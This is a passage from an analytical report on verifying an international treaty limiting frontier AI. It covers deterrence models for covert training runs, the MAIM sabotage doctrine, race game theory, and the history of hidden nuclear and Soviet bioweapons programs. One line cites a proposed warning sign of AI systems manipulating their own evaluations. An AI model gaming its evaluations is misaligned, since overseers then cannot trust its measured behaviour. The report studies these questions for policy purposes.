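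The timing of inspections matters as well as their number. Avenhaus considers a violation whose value grows steadily over a year, with a thorough inspection at the end that is certain to find it. With no other checks, the penalty has to exceed the whole year's gain to deter the violation. One perfect extra inspection during the year halves the necessary penalty if the cheater can see when it happens and start after the inspectors leave. If the cheater has to plan without knowing whether the inspection has happened, the necessary penalty drops to 37 percent of the year's gain. The model suits a violation such as running extra chips for profit, but not a secret AI system that is worth little until it is finished.

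### When the cheater expects to win for good

Sanctions imposed three years late still hurt a country that gained a modest advantage by cheating, but they matter very little to a leader who expects that by then nobody will be strong enough to impose them.

Suppose that rivals eventually discover 95 percent of violations, but only 29 percent within the six months that a crash program takes, and that the gain from cheating is nine times the penalty. A state considering an ordinary violation complies, because 95 percent exceeds the 90 percent needed to deter it. A state that expects a decisive advantage counts only the 29 percent, because it thinks a finished system will protect it from later punishment. The deterrence condition has the same form as before, but p is now the chance that others stop the program before it is complete, and threatening harsher sanctions after completion does not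 raise that chance.

Harsher penalties for programs that rivals stop in time would still help deter cheating, because the cheater would suffer them. But if a leader values permanent victory at a thousand times the worst penalty anyone can impose, the program must fail 99.9 percent of the time for deterrence to work. Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens penalties for an action, from deterrence by denial, which makes the action unlikely to succeed. Deterring someone who expects a permanent victory, rightly or wrongly, depends almost entirely on denial.

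### Why states refuse to be transparent

Closer monitoring would help with all of this, and any state that wants a deal can offer it by letting the other side inspect. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) therefore argues that the usual explanation for the scarcity of arms control, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete.

In their model, one state can build weapons secretly, and the other can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. A deal lets both sides avoid the resulting losses. The first state keeps the deal if the chance that its cheating is detected, multiplied by what it would lose if the deal ended, exceeds its expected gain from the weapons. The penalty for cheating is largely the loss of the deal, so it is small for a country that gains little from the treaty.

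Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would expose a violation at once, so neither country would be worse off militarily than if it had never signed. In practice, inspectors also learn things like where a base is weak or which officials might change sides. A treaty therefore needs enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack using what it has learned. If deterring cheating takes more access than is safe to give, no treaty can work.

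They find this trade-off between transparency and security in three very different settings. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s even when it had no weapons left to hide, because Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use the inspections to overthrow it. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The great powers did manage to limit large warships in that period, because spies could count them without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside.

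The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of all military spending in the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in important cases, but we can't tell from this share how much of the spending a solution would have prevented. A count by Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight. This fits the theory, although some governments may not have cared enough about those agreements to pay for inspectors.

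Frontier AI has features of both the easy and the hard cases. Large data centers are about as visible as warships, and in some countries private firms own most of them. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, private ownership should make inspection less threatening. But the same chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day, and a government that runs its AI through the military would have much more to hide.

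In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that a feedback loop worsens the trade-off for AI. His test case is an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, a monitor might want chip inventories, network traffic and records of how heavily the chips are used. This information would also reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable work.

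The inspected state responds by restricting the data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the monitoring state cite this doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which revive the fear of spying. Better AI tools don't necessarily end this cycle, because they help the monitor find violations in limited data but also extract secrets from it. The inspected state also has to consider what future systems might infer from records the monitor keeps.

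Daley illustrates the politics of verification with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not an engineering calculation. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

Daley suggests two ways to slow the loop. First, the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and let the inspected state check what the system collected. Second, the parties should test evasion methods together under agreed conditions before they negotiate, so that nobody can invent a new technical objection each time a deal is close. He admits that the first is unproven against a hostile government. He argues for the direction of the loop's effect but doesn't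 estimate its strength. The loop could be weak if a yes-or-no answer about chip use turns out to be enough for both sides. It also applies mainly to declared sites. Searching the rest of a country for a hidden building means looking into places that have nothing to do with AI.

### After detection

In the 1961 *Foreign Affairs* essay *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the risk of discovery deters a violator only if it fears losing more from the victim's reaction than it gains by cheating. The victim may hesitate to react because the evidence is disputed, because its voters don't want a new arms race, or because admitting the violation would mean admitting that the treaty had failed. Nuclear cheaters have faced anything from years of negotiation to air strikes.

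Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members would first respond to a violation with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the offending project and, as a last resort, destroy the infrastructure it runs on. The draft relies on leaders who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and who would therefore carry out threats that look wildly disproportionate today. Leaders who signed mainly for diplomatic reasons might not go beyond pressure and sanctions.

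Each rung also takes time. If rivals need three months to force a halt, they have to find a ten-month program within its first seven months. At a 50 percent yearly detection rate, their chance of finding it in time is 33 percent, compared with 44 percent if they could halt it immediately. If they first wait another three months to see whether sanctions work, the chance falls to 21 percent. Daley similarly writes that finding a model after somebody has trained and copied it provides "information, not a warning". He wants a rapid procedure for challenging a suspicious site, followed by graduated consequences such as closer inspection or suspended market access.

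Economic pressure may be more useful for getting a treaty than for stopping a violation already under way. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Once a country has chips in a hidden building, a trade restriction would have to change its leaders' minds before the training run ended.

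Much would depend on whether governments had agreed beforehand what they would react to. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, or growing attempts by AI systems to manipulate their evaluations. Developers would pause specified steps when these signs appeared. Wagman, who formerly led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and to carry consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice. Her signs are useful for judging a project that outsiders can examine, but few of them would be visible from outside a secret one.

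### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose to deter a race without relying on a treaty. They argue that if a rival were building a system that could threaten a great power's survival, that power would sabotage the project, and that since every great power knows this, none can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The similarity is loose, because MAIM threatens a project rather than a country.

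Their escalation ladder starts with spying and covert sabotage, such as hackers or insiders spoiling a training run. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, then physical strikes on the buildings. They think the threat already exists because a large AI project would be easy to sabotage, and that a treaty with no force behind it would be ineffective. MAIM is deterrence by denial, which makes it better suited than sanctions to deterring a cheater who expects to win permanently.

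IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into separate claims, any of which could be false. For instance, China must expect an American superintelligence to threaten its survival, and must also be willing to attack to prevent one from being built. It might expect this threat and still not attack, because attacking American territory would also threaten its survival.

RAND researchers have been more critical. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of them calls MAIM thought-provoking but says the basic threat "just isn't credible". Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

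Even fairly accurate intelligence can produce mostly false alarms when a covert program is unlikely. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a rival has one, and that analysts would raise an alarm in 90 percent of cases if it did and 5 percent if it didn't. When they raise an alarm, the chance that the program exists is only 27 percent, so a government that attacked on every alarm would be wrong almost three times out of four.

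Hendrycks and colleagues answered part of this in their original paper. The ladder begins with covert sabotage, so a state has options well short of war, and it can spoil one training run without hitting every data center in the country. They also say the standoff would be more stable if governments told each other clearly what they would do at each step, built large data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allowed enough inspection to prevent mistaken attacks. These are sensible answers to the worry about escalation, but they largely leave each government to judge when to attack.

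MAIM also works differently against a covert program than against an open breakout. The objection about hundreds of targets is strong when a superpower uses all its declared data centers for forbidden work. But the 10,000 chips in the example are in a single building, which a rival could probably disable if it knew the address. The rival would first have to find the building and be sure it was the right one. A cheater who takes the threat of sabotage seriously also has good reason to hide better and spread the work over more sites.

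### Whether restraint is in each side's interest

The models so far assume that states are tempted to cheat. Two law professors, Martin and Kelly (2026), argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that governments can constrain development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

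The standard objection to pausing AI development is that countries face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. A country gains by racing ahead if its rival pauses, and has to race to avoid falling behind if its rival races. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the competition this way. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven in Belgium, describes this objection and then argues that racing is not always the best strategy.

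Babic and Wong (2026) prefer the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to stay for the stag if the other stays, but doesn't want to be left waiting for it alone. The trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe has the same structure.

Which game it is depends largely on how dangerous the players think the technology is. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, winning a race against a restrained rival is worth 5, an even race is worth 1 and falling behind is worth 0. A catastrophe costs everyone 10. The numbers are invented, but they make the disagreement easy to see:

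| Chance of catastrophe | Rival restrains itself: restrain / race | Rival races: restrain / race |
|---|---|---|
| 10% if anyone races | 3 / 3.5 | −1 / −0.1 |
| 20% if anyone races | 3 / 2 | −2 / −1.2 |
| 20% from each country that races | 3 / 2 | −2 / −3 |

At 10 percent, racing is better in both columns, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, the best choice is to do what the rival does, as in the stag hunt. In the last row, each racer adds an independent risk, so restraint is better even if the rival races. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches the same conclusion with a more general model. If only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, restraint is the best response to a racing rival only when catastrophe is certain. If the loser's AI can cause one too, restraint is the best response over a much wider range of risks.

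Martin and Kelly's thesis is therefore plausible for governments that think the danger is high and shared. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues the opposite, that Washington and Beijing both race despite understanding that the technology is unsafe, because everyone bears the risk of extinction but only the winner gains supremacy. In the invented numbers, raising the prize for winning alone from 5 to 10 would make racing attractive again at a 20 percent risk, because racing would then be worth 6, twice as much as mutual restraint.

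The beliefs that determine the game also affect how reliably inspectors must detect cheating. If discovery ends the treaty and leads to an open race, the first row gives a gain of 0.5 from successful cheating and a loss of 3.1 from being caught, both compared with restraint, so a 14 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. Where leaders see no danger at all, the gain and loss are both 2, and the required chance rises to 50 percent. Persuading a government that superintelligence is dangerous may therefore improve compliance as much as adding a lot of inspectors.

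A July 2026 paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China favors AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In its account, American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own rules had no effect. The paper compares this to German evasion of the Versailles Treaty and to Soviet conduct in the Cold War. If the paper is right about China's intentions, that is a strong argument against an unverified treaty. It is a weaker argument against a verified one, because in Coe and Vaynman's model good monitoring makes it unnecessary to know what the other side intends. The case for a verified treaty then depends on whether the United States and China would both accept monitoring that good.

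### Inputs nobody has measured

No one has reliable numbers to put into the inequality. Nobody has measured what a secret lead would be worth to a government, or how much its leaders think sanctions and sabotage would hurt it. Technical tests can measure how well a method finds a particular kind of hidden chip, but not the yearly chance of catching a state that knows the method and is trying to defeat it. Nor has anyone measured how often governments would act on a finding, how long they would take, or how many false alarms they would tolerate before they began to ignore new ones.

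A potential cheater's beliefs may be the hardest input to estimate. A 90 percent chance of discovery deters a government only if the government believes in it, and inspectors make that harder when they keep their methods secret to protect them. The models also treat a state as a single rational decision-maker. A ministry might cheat against its country's interest if it would gain prestige from a secret success while the country bore most of the penalty.

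A treaty's designers can still start from the chance of stopping a program in time and calculate how highly a government can value success before the penalty fails to deter it. A 75 percent chance deters any government that values success at less than three times the penalty. At 44 percent, the figure for the ten-month run, the limit is about 0.8 times the penalty, and at 29 percent it is 0.4 times. Negotiators could then debate whether any plausible leader would value a secret lead so little.

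## The historical record of nuclear inspections and hidden weapons programs

Nobody has run an inspection system for AI, so the best evidence on how likely cheaters are to be caught comes from older weapons treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the longest record of inspections. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any, and the agency checks that they keep the promise. Iraq, North Korea and Iran all hid nuclear work while they belonged to the treaty. The Soviet Union hid a huge biological weapons program under a 1972 convention that had no inspectors.

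### How nuclear safeguards work

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is the isotope U-235. Most power plants use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent U-235, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Fast-spinning machines called centrifuges enrich the uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant chemically separates it from the spent fuel.

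The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. A state first declares its nuclear facilities, hands over their designs and reports how much material each one holds. Inspectors compare the buildings with the designs and measure the material themselves. The accounting resembles a stock-take in a shop:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, an error of 1 percent is 80 kg, enough for several bombs. Accounting therefore works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, and less well for plants that process large amounts of liquid or powder.

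Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. Inspectors can see from a broken seal that someone has opened a container, and cameras record anyone moving material out of a storeroom. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with a cloth to collect environmental samples. Laboratories can find microscopic uranium particles in these samples and measure how enriched they are, so an operator who declares 5 percent enrichment and secretly makes 60 percent is likely to leave evidence.

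The IAEA decides how much missing material it must be able to detect, and how quickly, based on how much material and time it takes to make a bomb. It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It bases its timeliness goals on estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into finished bomb parts. The goals below apply where the IAEA has not yet concluded that a country has no undeclared nuclear activities.

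| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

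The conversion times apply to a state that has already built and tested everything else it needs for the bomb. If that state holds plutonium metal, it could have the bomb's plutonium parts ready three weeks before the one-month goal runs out.

Budgets as well as physics influence these numbers. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money. A compute threshold in an AI treaty would probably come under the same budget pressure, because a lower threshold means more sites to check.

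Inspectors can't measure everything, so they pick items at random. The IAEA counts a 90 percent chance of detection as high and 20 percent as low. If a store has N containers, a thief must empty d of them to get a significant quantity, and inspectors accept a chance β of missing the theft, they need to check roughly

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

If a facility has 1,000 containers holding 1 kg of plutonium each, a thief has to empty eight to get a significant quantity of 8 kg. Inspectors then have to open about 250 containers for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one empty, but only 28 for a 20 percent chance. If a significant quantity is 4 kg, the thief has to empty only four containers, and inspectors have to open about 440 for a 90 percent chance.

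These probabilities apply only to declared material, not to uranium that a state enriches in an undeclared building.

The system covers most of the world, but not evenly. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the five nuclear-armed members of the NPT, including the United States and China, have voluntary agreements under which the agency checks only selected facilities. The two countries whose consent matters most for an AI treaty have therefore never had to accept the comprehensive inspections that most other countries accept.

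### Iraq and the origin of the Additional Protocol

Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After Israel bombed a reactor there in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government began secretly developing ways to enrich uranium. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter. Iraq also built large undeclared plants elsewhere. It kept the scale of the program hidden for about nine years, while the IAEA found nothing wrong with the material it checked.

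The Gulf War of 1991 ended the concealment. As a condition of the ceasefire, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. Iraq at first declared that it had no material or facilities usable for weapons. Its second declaration listed the known peaceful sites fairly accurately but left out the plants built for the weapons program. An Iraqi defector and American satellite images helped inspectors find the program's equipment. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying it away from a base near Fallujah while Iraqi guards fired into the air. The program was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected (Hirsch, 2004).

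Outsiders learned of a second Iraqi secret only in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash program to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make one bomb within months. Inspectors came about every six months, so the plan depended on finishing the important steps between two visits. In November 1990 they found the fuel still in place. Bombing stopped the project in January 1991, before Iraq had a weapon.

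Inspectors then destroyed what remained of the nuclear program. This was effective, but it depended on a war that other countries had fought to free Kuwait and on a defeated government that could not refuse.

Iraq also changed how the IAEA works in other countries. Until then, the IAEA acknowledges, safeguards had focused mainly on what states declared. In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, named for the two years it was planned to take. According to DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, the agency's board in 1995 approved the measures that existing agreements already allowed, including environmental sampling during inspections and unannounced visits. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory, traces the rest of the reform to experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea.

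The remaining measures needed new legal authority, and in May 1997 the board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also report on its uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. This reporting makes a hidden plant harder to supply. Inspectors can also ask to visit places that the state never declared. They must give at least 24 hours' notice for these visits, and at least two hours for certain inspections at declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

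Even so, inspectors have to know which building to ask to see, and a state can stay outside the protocol. Dillon, a former IAEA official, writes that the protocol gives inspectors considerably less access and freedom than they had in Iraq after the war. No government has accepted as much access as Iraq did without first losing a war.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. It told them it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one experiment in 1990. The inspectors took samples and found this was false.

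Inspectors dated North Korea's plutonium by measuring how much of one isotope had decayed into another element, americium. Separating plutonium chemically removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate, so the ratio of americium to that isotope shows when the separation took place. The samples indicated several rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. North Korea had therefore probably made more plutonium than it admitted, and the CIA thought it might have enough for one or two bombs.

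Within months, inspectors had found that North Korea was lying about its plutonium, roughly three years after the first undeclared separation. American satellite photographs then pointed to two hidden waste sites where inspectors might have learned how much plutonium was missing. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

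The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but a war would have exposed millions of people in Seoul to North Korean artillery. In October 1994 the two governments agreed instead that North Korea would freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors sealed about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for roughly five bombs, and monitored them for eight years.

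Meanwhile, North Korea was working secretly on uranium enrichment, which inspectors did not monitor under the freeze. American intelligence concluded in 2002 that North Korea was buying equipment for an enrichment plant. The deal collapsed when the United States confronted it. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals, covered the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It left the NPT the next month, separated the plutonium and tested a bomb in October 2006.

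In 2002 and 2003 North Korea broke out openly, and the broken seals alerted other governments within days. Its first nuclear test came nearly four years later, fourteen years after the first suspicious sample. Detection did not stop the bomb because no government wanted to risk a war, and because China and South Korea feared what would happen if sanctions made the North collapse.

### Iran from Natanz to the 2015 deal

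Iran began its secret work on centrifuges around 1985. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a large underground enrichment plant near Natanz. Western intelligence agencies may have known already, and some people suspect that one of them passed the information to the group. The program had stayed out of public view for about 17 years.

Iran's defense relied on a gap in the rules. Under the rules that applied to Iran at the time, a state normally had to submit the design of a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, as the IAEA explains in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran could therefore excavate a huge site and start installing centrifuges there without telling the IAEA. It had, however, broken other rules, for example by importing and processing uranium without reporting it. In 2003 it accepted a newer rule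 that requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build. An AI treaty with a similar delay would let a government finish a data center before it had to declare it.

Iran suspended enrichment after the discovery, then resumed it in 2006. The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December, more than four years after the exiles' announcement.

Iran had also started building a smaller plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Foreign intelligence services found it and watched it for some time. In September 2009 Iran learned that they knew about the plant and disclosed it in a letter to the IAEA. A few days later the American, British and French leaders announced the discovery. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium a year. Fordow is the best example of timely detection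 among these cases because the plant was found before it began operating.

Diplomats now needed a way to compare possible deals, and they settled on breakout time. Arms controllers had talked since the Cold War about one side "breaking out" of a missile treaty. For Iran, breakout time came to mean the time it would need to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, usually taken as 25 kg, if it ran its known centrifuges as fast as it could. This is narrower than breakout time for an AI program, because it leaves out building the bomb and any preparation at a secret site.

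Breakout time depends mainly on the number of centrifuges, their speed and the enrichment of the uranium they start with. The starting enrichment matters because going from natural uranium to the 3.67 percent that suits a power station takes about three quarters of the work of enriching it to bomb grade. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, half of them running, and several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. American officials put its breakout time at two to three months.

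The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, lengthened this to about a year through physical limits:

- Iran could enrich with only 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, all at Natanz, for ten years. It moved the spare machines into storage under IAEA seals.
- It could keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride, a gas when heated, and could not enrich above 3.67 percent, for 15 years. It sent most of its stock to Russia.
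- It could not enrich uranium at Fordow for 15 years.

A rough calculation shows why this adds up to a year. Specialists measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,800 of them. Each of the old centrifuges does about 0.9 a year, so 5,060 centrifuges would need almost 13 months. Starting with the permitted stock of low-enriched uranium would save only two or three months, because it contained about a quarter of what a bomb requires. Reinstalling the spare centrifuges would also take time, and inspectors would see it.

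The deal also included measures against secret plants, which the breakout calculation does not cover. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, and inspectors monitored its uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, so a hidden plant would have needed hidden supplies of both uranium and centrifuges. If Iran refused access to a suspicious site, a dispute procedure would settle the matter within 24 days. The parties thought this was fast enough to detect uranium enrichment, which leaves traces for years, but critics objected that evidence of other weapons work could disappear in that time.

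The physical limits worked while Iran observed them. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. By that November it had enough uranium enriched to around 20 and 60 percent to produce the weapon-grade material for one bomb, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2021). Enriching uranium from 60 percent to weapon grade takes less than 2 percent of the work needed to get there from natural uranium. In July 2024 the US secretary of state said Iran's breakout time was probably one or two weeks.

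### What inspectors could see in Iran after the strikes

The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. The stockpile contained about 265 kg of U-235, more than ten significant quantities. On 12 June the agency's board formally found that Iran was breaking its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

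The inspectors stopped work and left the country for their own safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that at the end of July the agency reminded Iran of its goal of checking highly enriched uranium every month, which the agency had already missed. The inspectors could still study commercial satellite images, and in August they returned to the Bushehr power station, which the bombing had not damaged. An agreement signed in Cairo in September set out procedures for their return to other sites, but Iran ended it in November.

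Satellite images can show damage and movement but reveal little about what is inside a mountain. In February 2026 the IAEA saw vehicles regularly using the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked for access, and Iran replied that military attacks had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and verification stopped for a second time. In its June report the IAEA said that it could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, or the number of its centrifuges. It had lost access to the workshops that make centrifuges more than four years before the first attack.

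Negotiators have tried to repair this. A draft American-Iranian memorandum in June required Iran at a minimum to dilute its enriched uranium (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). A week later, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said this could happen only after a final deal (AP, *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites*, 2026). In November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik summarized an Al Arabiya report that mentioned a Qatari and Pakistani plan to cap enrichment at 3.67 percent (*US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

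By the IAEA board's meeting on 19 November, none of this had restored access to the bombed sites. The agency had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Former officials interviewed by Furlong in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* think that success will depend on how much access inspectors eventually get.

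Bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants, which lengthened the time needed to make weapon-grade uranium there. But nobody outside Iran can now calculate its breakout time with much confidence, because they don't know what material and machines it has left. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) names a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain as a possible place to rebuild. Governments planning to sabotage or bomb a forbidden AI project face the same trade-off, because an attack may destroy the chips they know about but end the inspections that would have helped them find the others.

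### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought such weapons had little military use, so it did not insist on stronger verification.

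The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and helped run it as one of its three depositaries, while enlarging its own secret weapons program. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, which appeared to do civilian drug and vaccine research but did much of its work for weapons. Biopreparat, the military and other ministries eventually employed tens of thousands of people in the program. Civilian biology provided good cover because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon.

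An accident nearly exposed the program in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected a weapons plant, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several respected Western scientists found this explanation plausible. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson settled the matter only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. In a 1994 paper in *Science*, the team mapped where the victims had been on one particular day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

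The decisive evidence came from an insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in October 1989, about 14 years after the convention came into force. He described a program far larger than Western analysts had imagined. American and British leaders raised the program privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, partly because they did not want to weaken a reformer whose cooperation they needed on other matters. Visitors toured four sites in January 1991, after their hosts had had time to prepare.

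Boris Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet biological weapons program in 1992 and ordered it to end, and Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit. The teams saw civilian sites but never the main military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. These measures closed much of Biopreparat but did not establish what the army kept. The United States still accuses Russia of having an offensive program.

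Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991 and found nothing. Without inspections, the Biological Weapons Convention had neither exposed the Soviet program nor reassured the Soviets that the United States was complying.

### How the programs came to light

These four countries provide six separate discoveries, leaving aside Iraq's 1990 crash program, which the war stopped before anyone knew of it.

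| Hidden work | Years hidden, roughly | What exposed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi enrichment | 9 | War, then inspections imposed on the loser | Inspectors dismantled it |
| North Korean plutonium | 3 | Inspectors' samples, then satellite images | An eight-year freeze, then a bomb |
| North Korean enrichment | 5 | American intelligence | The freeze collapsed |
| Iranian centrifuges and Natanz | 17 | An exile group, perhaps with foreign help | Pauses, sanctions, a deal that broke down, bombing |
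| Fordow | 3 | Foreign intelligence | Limits under the same deal, later bombing |
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 | A defector | Partial closure |

Routine inspection exposed one of the six cases, foreign intelligence two, defectors or exiles two, and war one. These categories overlap a good deal. A defector helped inspectors in Iraq, and after exiles told inspectors where to look in Iran, inspectors used samples to establish what Iran had done. Routine inspection never found an undeclared plant at an unknown location. Its one discovery was that North Korea had lied about plutonium at a site inspectors were already visiting.

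Inspections were still useful beyond what this count measures. Iraq had to build a secret enrichment industry because inspectors were watching its declared material. This took extra money and years, which gave other countries more time to find it. Inspectors can also counter a false accusation. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program. The American government insisted otherwise and invaded, but its own investigators later concluded that the agency had been right.

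The table shows six discoveries in about 51 years of concealment, which crudely implies a roughly 11 percent chance of discovery per year. At that rate, outsiders would have about a 9 percent chance of finding a ten-month training run before it finished, compared with 44 percent if the yearly chance were 50 percent, as assumed earlier. The historical rate is probably too low for a treaty with strong search powers, since inspectors were not looking for undeclared sites for much of this period. But these cases give little support to the assumption that intelligence agencies will find a secret AI project within months.

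Responses were even less successful than detection. Only Iraq's program ended for good, and ending it took a war. The freeze in North Korea and the 2015 deal with Iran each gained several years, which may well have made them worthwhile, but neither outlasted the political bargain behind it. In the North Korean plutonium case, 20 months passed between the demand for a special inspection and the freeze. A cheater that needed only ten months would have finished in that time, even if inspectors had caught it on its first day.

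### Programs missing from the record

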